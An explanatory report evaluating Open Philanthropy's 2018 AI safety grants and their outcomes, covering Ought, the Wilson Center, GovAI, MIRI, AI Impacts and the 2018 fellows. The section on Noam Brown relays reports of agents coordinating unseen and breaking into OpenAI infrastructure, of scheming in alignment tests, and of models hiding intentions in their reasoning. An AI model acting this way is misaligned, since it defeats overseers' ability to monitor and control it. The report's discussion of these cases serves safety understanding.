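# Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants and later evaluations of them

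## What Open Philanthropy funded in 2018 and the reasons it gave

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a US grantmaker that mostly directs the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2018 its programme on risks from advanced artificial intelligence made nine grants of more than $10,000, worth about $4.14 million at the amounts first announced. The money went to university laboratories, students, a policy forum in Washington and a few small research organisations. Four years later, Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to estimate each grant's value as a multiple of another grant's, and described the exercise in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*.

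### The programme and its appetite for failure

*Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Open Philanthropy's public introduction to the programme, said that machines might come to outperform people in nearly all intellectual domains within decades, and that misuse, accidents or harmful effects on society could then plausibly reach the scale of a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy therefore looked for technical research that could make accidents less likely, and for strategy and policy work that could prepare society for major advances. In *Potential risks from advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), programme officer Daniel Dewey similarly separated misalignment risks (whether AI systems will reliably do what people want) from strategic risks (how influential actors will react to powerful AI).

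Open Philanthropy had doubts about the cause from the start. In its 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it conceded that a funder trying to do good in this area could easily do harm, for instance by contributing to inaccurate press coverage that leads to premature regulation.

Open Philanthropy went ahead anyway, in keeping with its general policy on risk. In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, argued that a few enormous successes probably account for a large share of the good philanthropy does, so a funder should accept many failures to find them. Open Philanthropy was willing to back work with more than a 90% chance of failing if its expected value (the size of each possible outcome times its probability, added up) was high enough. Karnofsky gave the example of two $1 million grants, one that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths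 and another that would have a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy would call them equally promising, since 0.1 × 5,000 is also 500.

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 Open Philanthropy post, shows how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. In its example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and no effect otherwise, is worth 40 units in expectation, or $25,000 a unit. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers the expected value to 20 units, or $50,000 a unit. Open Philanthropy reported encountering this uncertainty about harm more often in AI governance than in technical research. The failures it was willing to accept were mainly those in which a grant had no effect.

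The public explanations need to be read with some care, because the staff who investigated the grants usually did not write them. Each grant had an investigator who examined the proposal and argued for it internally. As of 2016, Karnofsky and Tuna also had to sign off. Other staff then turned the internal case into a public page. Open Philanthropy divided the work this way so that investigators would not avoid good grants merely because they were hard to explain. Most of the 2018 pages open with a note that the investigator reviewed the text but did not write it. A short page is thus weak evidence of a short investigation. Some of the awards were also discretionary grants, which were smaller, went through a lighter approval process and usually got only a brief public explanation.

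### The nine grants

| Recipient | Month in 2018 | Amount | Share | Purpose | Investigator |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| UC Berkeley (Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar) | November | $1,145,000 | 27.6% | Generative models for robustness and interpretability | No name given |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | May | $1,135,000 (later $1,245,000) | 27.4% | PhD support for seven students over five years | Daniel Dewey |
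| Ought | May | $525,000 | 12.7% | General support for research on deliberation | Daniel Dewey |
| University of Oxford (Allan Dafoe) | No month given | $429,770 | 10.4% | Research on the global politics of AI | Nick Beckstead |
| Wilson Center | Probably July | $400,000 | 9.7% | AI policy seminars over two years | Luke Muehlhauser |
| Two scholarships | No month given | about $159,000 | 3.8% | Degree costs of two AI researchers | Daniel Dewey |
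| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | June | $150,000 | 3.6% | Stipends for people moving into AI safety | Claire Zabel |
| AI Impacts | June | $100,000 | 2.4% | General support over two years | Daniel Dewey |
| Stanford University (Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr) | July | $100,000 | 2.4% | Machine learning security research | Daniel Dewey |
| **Total** | | **about $4,144,000** | **100%** | | |

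Berkeley and the fellowship together received 55% of the money. The fellowship figure changed after the announcement. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists it as $1,135,000, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists it as $1,245,000 and warns that tuition and exchange rates could change it again. At the higher figure, the nine grants total about $4.25 million.

Much of this money went to people early in their careers. The fellowship, the scholarships and the MIRI stipends make up 35% of the total, and the Berkeley money, which also supported students, brings that to 62%. Work on strategy and policy (Oxford, the Wilson Center and AI Impacts) received 22%. By 2025 the programme had made more than 320 grants worth over $450 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, so the nine grants from 2018 account for less than 1% of the money.

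### The stated reasons

Good Ventures gave the least justification for the largest grant. Its *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* describes in two sentences what were in fact two grants over three years. Abbeel and Tamar, both machine learning researchers, would pay PhD students and summer undergraduates to study generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. The students would apply these models to classifiers, to systems that learn by imitation and to systems that learn by trial and error. Good Ventures did not explain why this approach or these two researchers deserved over $1 million.

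Open Philanthropy gave more detail about the fellowship. It chose seven students from more than 180 applicants for their academic record, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in putting the long-term effects of AI at the centre of their research. The amount first announced works out at roughly $162,000 per student. Open Philanthropy gave the students a broad mandate to decide for themselves which research would be most valuable, and their subjects at the time ranged from provably reliable machine learning to poker and the way people acquire language. It also wanted them to form a community, with gatherings once or twice a year and "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence".

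Open Philanthropy described the two scholarships as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety by supporting qualified early-career researchers who shared its values. The MIRI grant was also meant to grow the field. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, planned to pay programmers and other technically skilled people for three to six months while they considered changing careers. Open Philanthropy repeated MIRI's reasoning that a stipend makes it easier to leave a job. Both awards were discretionary.

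Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for its $100,000 grant to Stanford, which was among the smallest of the nine. It considered Tramèr a very strong PhD student. It also expected excellent work in machine learning security, the study of how learned models behave in the worst case (such as under deliberate attack), to matter a great deal for AI safety. Finally, it thought more money in neighbouring fields would nudge them in a helpful direction. It called the gift "a small nudge", a modest claim that is very hard to check.

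Open Philanthropy funded the Wilson Center, a non-partisan forum in Washington, because it believed that a series of in-depth seminars could inform decisions there and help find and empower influential experts, a key part of its AI policy strategy. For Dafoe's work at Oxford, Open Philanthropy published the topic and a note that it had supported the same research in 2017, when Dafoe was at Yale. AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about AI, received a discretionary renewal of a December 2016 grant, and Open Philanthropy gave no further reason.

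In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave a fuller rationale for the Oxford and Wilson grants. It explained that it often could not tell which intermediate goals in AI policy would help and which would backfire. Tighter regulation, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might push development towards countries with lower safety standards. It funded GovAI, the Oxford governance group around Dafoe, partly to find out which goals were worth pursuing, and it funded the Wilson Center so that governments would get better-informed advice. This case is coherent, but staff published it after the grants had been running for some time, so it is poor evidence of what they expected in 2018.

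### The Ought grant in detail

Open Philanthropy published a full case for only one of the nine grants, the one to Ought, a new nonprofit whose founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had been a researcher at Stanford. *Ought — General Support (2018)* sets out the research plan, the reasons for giving, the budget, the questions staff would ask later and the conditions for renewal.

Ought worked on "deliberation and amplification". This roughly means breaking the thinking needed to answer a hard question into smaller pieces and sharing them between people and machine learning systems, so that the whole process stays aligned with human interests even as the machines do more of the work. Stuhlmüller expected that people would eventually use AI to make wise decisions, and thought that pursuing a concrete version of that future would be useful because others could then criticise and improve it. Ought planned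 to begin with concepts and prototypes, and to move towards experiments and applications if the early results justified it.

Open Philanthropy gave four reasons:

- It considered this approach to AI safety both important and neglected.
- Paul Christiano was excited by Ought's plan, "and we trust his judgement".
- The plan looked flexible, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and adjust.
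- There were minor signs of a well-run organisation: a link with the Stanford researcher Noah Goodman, a place in a start-up accelerator, and some research, prototypes and public talks already done.

Only the first of these reasons is about the research itself. The second rests on the endorsement of Christiano, who was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, wrote the post it cited to explain the research, and funded Ought himself. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that a funder looking for rare successes should accept such ties, with precautions, rather than lose the advice of the people it trusts most. Still, the endorsement was not independent. Christiano's own grant also makes it harder to estimate counterfactual value, the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it, including funding from other sources. The two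 grants together were meant to cover one to three years of work, depending on the pace of hiring.

The budget covered up to four new employees by 2020 (three, according to another part of the same write-up), probably a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. Ought would publish mostly through online posts and code. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers and would treat any as a bonus, so a low paper count would not be a failure by its own criteria.

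Once a year, Dewey and another technical adviser were to call Stuhlmüller and review whatever Ought had published. They would ask about hiring, research, implementation, testing and any significant changes of plan, and whether other researchers were noticing or building on the work. Open Philanthropy thought Ought might want more money either to hire further while keeping reasonable reserves, or to keep a four-person team going after two to two and a half years. In either case, Dewey expected to "lean strongly toward renewal" if the research progress looked impressive to Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers, which mattered more for the time being than other measures of success.

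This is a soft test because it has no threshold and the judges were the funder and its advisers, including Christiano. But Ought could have failed it, and an evaluator can at least ask whether the research impressed the people it was meant to impress.

The other eight grants have no published equivalent. The public entries for the Wilson Center seminars give no target for how many officials should attend and no definition of an influential expert, and there is no target for how many people should end up working on safety because of the MIRI stipends. Even the longer fellowship page is mostly biographies. Karnofsky had wanted readers to be able to see the main pros and cons of a decision and the premises behind it. The one-paragraph pages fall well short of that, and the Ought page has no cons. Open Philanthropy gave these reasons before anyone could know the outcomes, and anyone judging the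 grants by their outcomes has to supply their own standard of success in nearly every case.

### What the grouping leaves out

Sempere grouped these nine awards by taking every 2018 award above $10,000 in the AI-risk category. Open Philanthropy never presented them as a set. His list has only eight entries because he mentions the scholarships to Michael Cohen and Dmitri Krasheninnikov only later in his text.

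The $10,000 floor makes little difference. It excludes two small grants for workshops. One was $7,500 for a workshop on specifying goals for learning systems, which Good Ventures' *GoalsRL — Workshop on Goal Specifications for Reinforcement Learning* dates to August 2018. The other was for a workshop on machine learning and computer security. Good Ventures recorded that grant as $2,539, and Open Philanthropy updated the amount to $6,771 in 2020.

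Restricting the set to one programme matters far more. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy also made an award to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Dafoe worked, for research on AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy. The commitment eventually reached $12,250,810, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. That is about three times the total of the nine grants. Part of it was for hiring and keeping staff in the institute's AI governance programme. The award falls outside Sempere's set because Open Philanthropy filed it under global catastrophic risks in general.

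Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records a September 2018 grant of $400,352 to the center, a Washington think tank. The grant paid for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to brief officials on the danger of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy later guessed that more than 90% of this grant supported AI governance, as it did for the Wilson Center seminars. It put the AI governance share below 35% for the Future of Humanity Institute award and two other 2018 renewals: $250,000 to the Future of Life Institute and $510,000 to the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

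Sorting grants by calendar year also leaves out the largest AI recommendation in Karnofsky's review of 2018, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, because Open Philanthropy's 2020 list dates that grant to 2019. It gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University, start-up funding over five years. The nine are therefore a convenient sample of the programme's small and mid-sized grants, but a poor guide to where most of its AI money was going.

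There is no sign of a 2018 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that provides services to university researchers, though it is sometimes listed among that year's grantees by mistake. Its first grant was $403,890 in July 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, the money was for BERI's core staff and for contractors who would help the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, since universities often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. The second grant, $250,000 in January 2019, was for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI, which Open Philanthropy believed could make more progress with more engineering help. When a third grant of $705,000 followed in November 2019, Good Ventures listed only the first two as earlier support for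 BERI.

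## What became of the grants to organisations

Five of the nine grants went to organisations or research groups: Ought, the Wilson Center, Allan Dafoe's group at Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy gave Ought and the Wilson Center a combined $925,000 in 2018, and by January 2022 it had given them another $5.76 million. Much of their later work therefore depended on funding they received after the 2018 grants.

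| Grantee | Date of later grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Ought | November 2019 | $1,000,000 | General support over two years |
| Ought | January 2020 | $1,593,333 | General support |
| Wilson Center | February 2020 | $368,440 | AI policy seminars over two years |
| Wilson Center | June 2020 | $496,540 | Additional seminars |
| Wilson Center | April 2021 | $291,214 | Pilot of an AI policy training programme |
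| Wilson Center | January 2022 | $2,011,251 | The training programme over two years |

### Ought's experiments

Ought called its method of splitting up hard questions "factored cognition". In the version Ought (2018) set out to explore, the people who handle the pieces "don't know the big picture". Someone who cannot judge a long, complicated argument may still be able to judge one step of it. If that held for hard questions in general, people could supervise AI systems whose reasoning is too long or too specialised for any one person to check.

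Ought's first experiments were small, totalling about 100 participant-hours in the second half of 2018 (Ought, 2018). In one format, 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations met online for an hour, mostly to work on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person usually had 90 seconds to answer a small question or split it further. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so they finished only a few. In the other format, people took ten-minute turns at a maths or programming puzzle and left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought treated the experiments as practice in running experiments, and said only that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

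In March 2019 Ought switched its participants from splitting up questions to answer them to splitting up the job of judging other people's answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Ought could also use answers from the best experts or AI systems available, and a method that ranks answers could later help to train AI.

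Ought turned the new task into a game. A judge has to decide what a music reviewer thinks of an album, but can read no more than 650 characters and so never sees the whole review. Two experts have read all of it. One is honest and the other tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer, but neither can misquote the text. The judge may ask up to six questions. Each question starts a new round, in which a different judge decides which of the two replies is honest, and the rounds continue until a judge can decide without asking another question.

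By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but they mostly did not. In one game, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design with fixed arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using quotations from the review and, in the longer version, intermediate claims that were each supported by quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Other participants rated single steps of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. If their combined rating for any step was too low, Ought classified the claim as false. The analysis covered 2,722 judgements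 and 49 claims, of which 24 were true.

| What the judges saw | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, intermediate claims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time, so the arguments did help. But these are best-case figures, because Ought chose the settings for each row (the method of combining ratings and the threshold for a valid step) after seeing the data. Under two other settings, accuracy for the longest arguments fell to 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

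The more serious limitation, which Ought acknowledged, is that its results did not show whether the longer arguments beat the shorter ones. Factored cognition is promising only if further splitting lets people handle harder questions, and the gap between 65% and 69% amounts to about two claims. The splitting itself caused some mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a short quotation.

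Ought planned to use deeper arguments and longer texts. Owain Evans shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). A reader, Wei Dai, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that no further update had appeared.

### From Ought to Elicit

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Ought during this work, with one grant in November 2019, soon after Ought reported that its method was not yet reliable, and another in January 2020, the same month as the film-review results. A committee on support for effective altruism set the size of the January grant by pooling its members' judgements. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, the pros and cons were similar to those in past write-ups, though the 2018 write-up had listed no cons.

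Ought then worked on forecasting and later on Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find academic papers, answer questions about them and summarise their findings. Ought kept part of its original idea. It argued for supervising how an AI system reaches an answer, not only the outcome, and it planned for Elicit to help researchers by breaking their questions into parts.

Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users when Ought set out its roadmap for 2022. By September 2023 it had more than 200,000, had raised $9 million from investors, and had become a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept an equity stake (Ought 2023). Three independent directors, including Evans and Paul Christiano, decided to sell with the help of an outside valuation.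 They expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, and said it might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

Elicit later raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, when it had more than 400,000 monthly users. In *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (August 2026), Prem Mohanty and Annamalai announced tools for shared projects. By October, Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* advertised more than five million researchers, but this is not a monthly figure, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier one.

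Ought's record on hiring matches what Open Philanthropy wanted in 2018 reasonably well. It took on a research engineer in November 2018 and a chief operating officer and a research intern in 2019, and used contractors for web development. It built software, ran experiments and published disappointing results along with encouraging ones. It also changed its plans when something failed, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. There is less evidence that other researchers were building on the work. Ought's updates mention collaborators, advisers and a board of ten academics to review its experiments, but no outside group that had taken up the method.

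Open Philanthropy cared most about whether the research impressed its own staff and technical advisers. The renewals suggest that it did, though the short public explanations do not name the advisers. Christiano, whose endorsement was one reason for the 2018 grant, was both a board member of Ought and a donor by 2019. The experiments did not meet the stricter test of showing that people with limited information could reliably supervise experts who knew more. They did show the obstacles fairly concretely, chiefly the time that splitting takes and how much judges disagree.

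Elicit is a clearer success, but only part of the credit can go to the 2018 grant. That money was meant to last one to three years, and Open Philanthropy's next two grants were about five times as large. The Future of Life Institute also awarded Ought $225,000 over two years, and Christiano and several others donated. Open Philanthropy gave the money for AI safety research, whereas Elicit is a commercial tool for scientists. Ought's board justified the spin-off partly by arguing that it may be important to keep AI as capable as possible of helping people reach good answers. Readers who accept that argument can count Elicit as a benefit to safety, while those who reject it have to judge the grant mostly on the experiments.

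### The Wilson Center seminars

The Wilson Center used its grants to teach government staff about AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* describes a free course of six weekly sessions, with separate series for Congress and the executive branch. The course was mainly for mid-level and senior staff, who heard from technologists and scholars about machine learning, bias, national security and China, and did a practical exercise on computers. Anyone who attended at least five sessions could join an alumni network with its own briefings and study trips.

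The Wilson Center planned to accept no more than 25 people for each course. In June 2020 the Wilson Center (2020) announced its sixth series on AI, so if the same limit applied throughout, at most 150 people could have attended the first six. The announcement also quoted two satisfied participants. One, who seems from the comment to be a congressional staff member, said the course helped their office decide whether to sponsor AI bills. Open Philanthropy wanted this kind of effect, but the Center chose the quotation for a press release, and it does not identify a bill or a decision that changed.

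The stated aims of the Wilson Center grants changed as the funding grew. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* replaces the original aim of informing decisions with the hope of making AI policy more prominent in Washington. Open Philanthropy returned to the original aim when it funded more seminars that June. Its text for the 2021 pilot, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*, gives no new reason, while Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* gives the ultimate goal as improving policymakers' access to technical expertise. None of these explanations includes a target or a result from the earlier seminars.

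Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the 2018 grant to the Wilson Center, reviewed Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants in 2020. He hoped the center would advise governments, especially on subjects such as technological competition between great powers, but he did not assess whether its seminars had changed anyone's decisions. He also listed governance work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, presumably "by only a very small amount", but he chose it regardless of whether Open Philanthropy had funded it.

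The programme was still active in 2024, when the Wilson Center scheduled three advanced or executive-branch courses between June and December. For 2025 it scheduled an advanced course from 21 March to 2 May and a congressional one from May to July, but in March President Trump ordered the Center to shrink to the minimum the law requires.

Reuters (2025), citing the *New York Times*, reported on 3 April that about 130 staff were on leave and that only five positions would remain. Four days later, Robin Bravender (2025, *Trump-targeted DC think tank cancels programs*) reported that the Center planned to cancel its programmes. By then, the dates of only three of the six spring sessions had arrived. Bravender's fuller account (2025, *Inside Trump’s takedown of a prominent DC think tank*) described fellows receiving termination notices and the Center's leader stepping down. The Center survived,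 but in September Bravender (2025, *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*) called it "a shell of its former self".

The AI courses almost certainly ended with these cuts. In November 2026 the Wilson Center's *Staff Team* listed ten people, none assigned to technology or AI training. The center now offers fellowships, briefings and masterclasses to Congress. Any lasting value from the seminars probably lies with the people who took them, since the organisation that taught them and kept them in touch has lost nearly all its staff.

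### Dafoe's group at Oxford

Dafoe's research group grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. By its own count, it produced two major reports and 15 academic publications that year, on subjects including public opinion, China, corporate intellectual property and whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it.

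This range suited a funder that did not yet know which policies would help. Dafoe similarly argued that uncertainty about the technology and the geopolitics called for a diverse portfolio of expertise. One of the more practical proposals was the windfall clause, under which AI developers would commit in advance to share a substantial part of any extremely large profits. GovAI says the proposal inspired a shared prosperity initiative at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body.

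Counting GovAI's publications overstates what the group did alone. OpenAI researchers led one report on verifying AI developers' claims, and only nine of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates. The effect of the 2018 grant is also hard to separate from that of other funding. GovAI thanked the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council as well as Open Philanthropy, which made another grant specifically for GovAI in 2020. GovAI also belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, which had its own, much larger award. The $429,770 grant from 2018 helped build the group, but nobody can attribute a particular report to it.

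Dafoe had already worked closely with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and had written a 2020 paper on cooperation between AI systems with six of its staff. He moved there in 2021. GovAI, to which the grant for his research had contributed, left Oxford the same year and became an independent non-profit under Ben Garfinkel, one of its researchers. It continued after the university in 2024 closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI had been based.

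### MIRI's stipends and AI Impacts' surveys

Buck Shlegeris, who handled applications for MIRI's retraining programme, gave the only detailed account of it. He reported that three people had received grants, all of whom he had met while recruiting for MIRI. Two had finished, and both had reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One then took a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to work on safety later. The third was still on a grant.

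One person moving into AI safety is a real result for a $150,000 grant, though far too little to establish a success rate. Shlegeris was looking for people who were already mostly sure they wanted to work on safety. Such people are more likely to use a stipend well, but also more likely to have entered the field without one. He knew of no other public information about the programme, and he did not say in his account how much of the money the programme had used.

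AI Impacts is best known for surveying AI researchers about what they expect from the technology. Its largest such survey, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading conferences and journals. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey from the year before. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

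These surveys gave people outside the field better evidence of expert opinion than anecdotes, though they measure what researchers believe, not whether they are right. The 2018 grant did not directly pay for any of the major surveys. AI Impacts ran the first in 2016, before the grant, and the next two in 2022 and 2023, after the two-year grant had ended. At most, the $100,000 helped keep a small organisation running between the first two.

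### What the renewals show

A renewal is some evidence in a grantee's favour, because the funder chose to pay again after seeing more of the grantee. Open Philanthropy had planned yearly calls with Ought, where it could ask about problems that were never made public. It renewed its support for the Wilson Center four times, and the last grant was by far the largest. It probably would not have done so if the seminars had been empty or badly run.

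A funder renews a grant because of what it expects next. Under its policy of backing unlikely successes, Open Philanthropy could reasonably pay for another attempt after an inconclusive one, and the Ought grants fit that pattern. Largely the same people also judged the original grants and the renewals. Daniel Dewey investigated both the 2018 and the 2019 grants to Ought, and Muehlhauser investigated the original Wilson Center grant and at least two of the later ones. If either was too optimistic at the start, he could easily have repeated the mistake in a renewal.

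A funder's satisfaction is especially weak evidence of a good effect in policy work. Open Philanthropy could observe whether officials came to the seminars and liked them, but not what those officials would have decided without the seminars or whether their actual decisions lowered the risk from AI. Muehlhauser wrote that even the governance work he found most helpful typically left some doubt about whether its effect was good or bad.

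## What became of the grants to researchers and students

The other four grants, about 61% of the money, funded the seven fellows, the two scholarship holders, and the researchers and students around Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley and Dan Boneh at Stanford. Many of their later careers are easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell how much those careers depended on Open Philanthropy, since strong students usually find other funding for their degrees.

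### The seven fellows

Open Philanthropy let the 2018 fellows choose their own research, asking only that they do whatever they judged most likely to make AI turn out well. Several fellows worked on topics that few people would call AI safety, which the terms allowed.

The table sorts the fellows by the main subject of their research after selection. Work counts as safety or robustness if it was mainly meant to make AI systems more reliable or easier to understand, as general capability if it was mainly meant to make them better at tasks, and as other science if AI was mainly a tool for studying something else.

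| Fellow | University | Main work after selection | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Resistance to deliberately misleading inputs | Safety or robustness |
| Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn without dangerous mistakes | Safety or robustness |
| Ruth Fong | Oxford | Explaining what image-recognition networks respond to | Safety or robustness |
| Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Game-playing systems, later reasoning models | General capability |
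| Michael Janner | UC Berkeley | Planning with learned models of the world | General capability |
| Chris Maddison | Oxford | Methods for optimisation and statistical inference | General capability |
| Jon Gauthier | MIT | How people understand language | Other science |

Raghunathan is the clearest success for safety. In 2020 she and colleagues at Stanford studied why training a model to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and showed that extra unlabelled data could reduce the loss of accuracy. She finished her PhD in 2021 with a prize-winning thesis and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. TWIML's *Aditi Raghunathan* describes her current aim as finding the root causes of failures in the most capable models and making those models safer and more reliable.

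Berkenkamp worked on safe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, some of which could wreck it. In one method he helped develop, the robot takes an action only if it calculates that it can very probably still return to a state known to be safe. In 2019, Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi published a method for finding the region of a picture that most affects a network's output. If a network recognises a boat mainly by the water around it, this kind of method can reveal the mistake.

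Janner helped develop a way of planning with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. These models usually produce pictures, but this one produced a whole sequence of actions at once. Maddison worked on faster ways of training models and fitting them to data. Gauthier compared language models with recordings of brain activity and helped build a public platform for testing whether the models follow grammatical rules.

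Most of those who finished took research posts. Maddison joined the University of Toronto and Fong went to Princeton to teach computer science. Berkenkamp joined Bosch's AI research centre, and Gauthier moved to the University of California, San Francisco, to study how the brain processes speech.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Berkenkamp's guarantees keep a robot from crashing, a much narrower goal than protecting the world from a powerful system with the wrong goals. Researchers could use Maddison's methods to train a more capable model just as easily as a safer one. Counting only research aimed at catastrophic risk would leave the first category nearly empty, since none of the seven biographies that Open Philanthropy published in 2018 mentions alignment or catastrophe.

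### Noam Brown and the purpose of the fellowship

Brown has probably had more influence on AI than any of the other six, and his work is the hardest to count for or against the grant. As a doctoral student he built Libratus and Pluribus, which beat leading professionals at no-limit poker. He then worked at Meta on CICERO, which he describes as the first AI to reach human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances. He later joined OpenAI, which lists him among 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

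In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) presented poker programs and reasoning models as two cases of progress through more computation. The lecture said that the cost of training had grown rapidly, while the cost of answering a question had stayed below a cent for ChatGPT without reasoning. Reasoning models spend more on answering. By September 2026 Brown was working on systems of many cooperating AI agents, which divide that computation among agents working in parallel. According to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, OpenAI had just used 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

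Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship to reduce risks from advanced AI. Someone who thinks that faster progress leaves too little time to make AI safe would count Brown's later work as a harm, possibly a large one. The fellowship's defenders can reply that it was meant to get excellent researchers to take the long-term effects of AI seriously, wherever they worked, and that having such people inside the leading companies is useful.

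There is some evidence that Brown does take them seriously. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese account of the September interview, 许 reports Brown's view that monitoring and isolating models can buy time but cannot replace solving alignment. Brown discussed an incident in which about 1,000 agents coordinated during training without human knowledge and eventually broke into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. He blamed the models' misaligned values, not the use of many agents together. He also thought that a 1% rate of cheating or scheming in alignment tests was too high, and that the rate should be at or close to zero.

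Reasoning models also gave safety researchers new material to study, because they write out intermediate steps that people or other programs can read. But Brown warned in the same interview that models were getting better at controlling what they write in these steps. Punishing a model for revealing bad intentions may teach it to hide them. This makes the safety benefit of his earlier work less secure than it may have looked when o1 appeared.

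None of this shows that the fellowship influenced Brown. His concern in 2026 could have come from what he saw at OpenAI, and he had completed Libratus before Open Philanthropy chose him. It would be wrong to blame the grant for the whole effect of o1 or to credit it with everything Brown does for safety.

### How much the money changed

Several of the others also had strong records in 2018. Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind, had won a best-paper award at a leading conference and was a founding member of the project that built the Go program AlphaGo. Fong had been a Rhodes Scholar. Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI. It seems unlikely that many of them would have left research without the fellowship.

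Raghunathan also won a Google PhD fellowship. If Open Philanthropy's money replaced money from Google or Stanford, part of its effect was to free that money for another student, and nobody evaluating the grant would think to look for that student. Open Philanthropy knew that this could happen. Bergal (2021), in the call for applicants *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, explicitly welcomed students who already had funding and were attracted by the programme's mission and community. The fellowship then paid a stipend of $40,000 a year and all tuition and fees, plus $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs.

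Funding can still affect what a student works on, even if the student would have finished anyway. Doctoral students often depend on grants their supervisors have won for particular projects, so a fellowship with no set topic makes it easier to change direction. A fellow who moved towards safety after 2018 would be the best evidence that this happened. Raghunathan's interests did shift towards the failures of frontier models, but she was working on reliability before the award, and the whole field was turning to those models. Brown and Janner mostly continued in the directions described in their applications.

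Evidence of a lasting community is also thin. According to Open Philanthropy, Dami Choi, one of the ten fellows chosen in 2020, was a student at Toronto supervised by David Duvenaud and Maddison. Maddison may have encouraged her to apply, but two people in the same small field could easily have ended up in the programme without that. Open Philanthropy also went on to fund Raghunathan's research group at Carnegie Mellon, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*. This is a good sign that it chose well originally, but it is little evidence of whether the fellows influenced each other.

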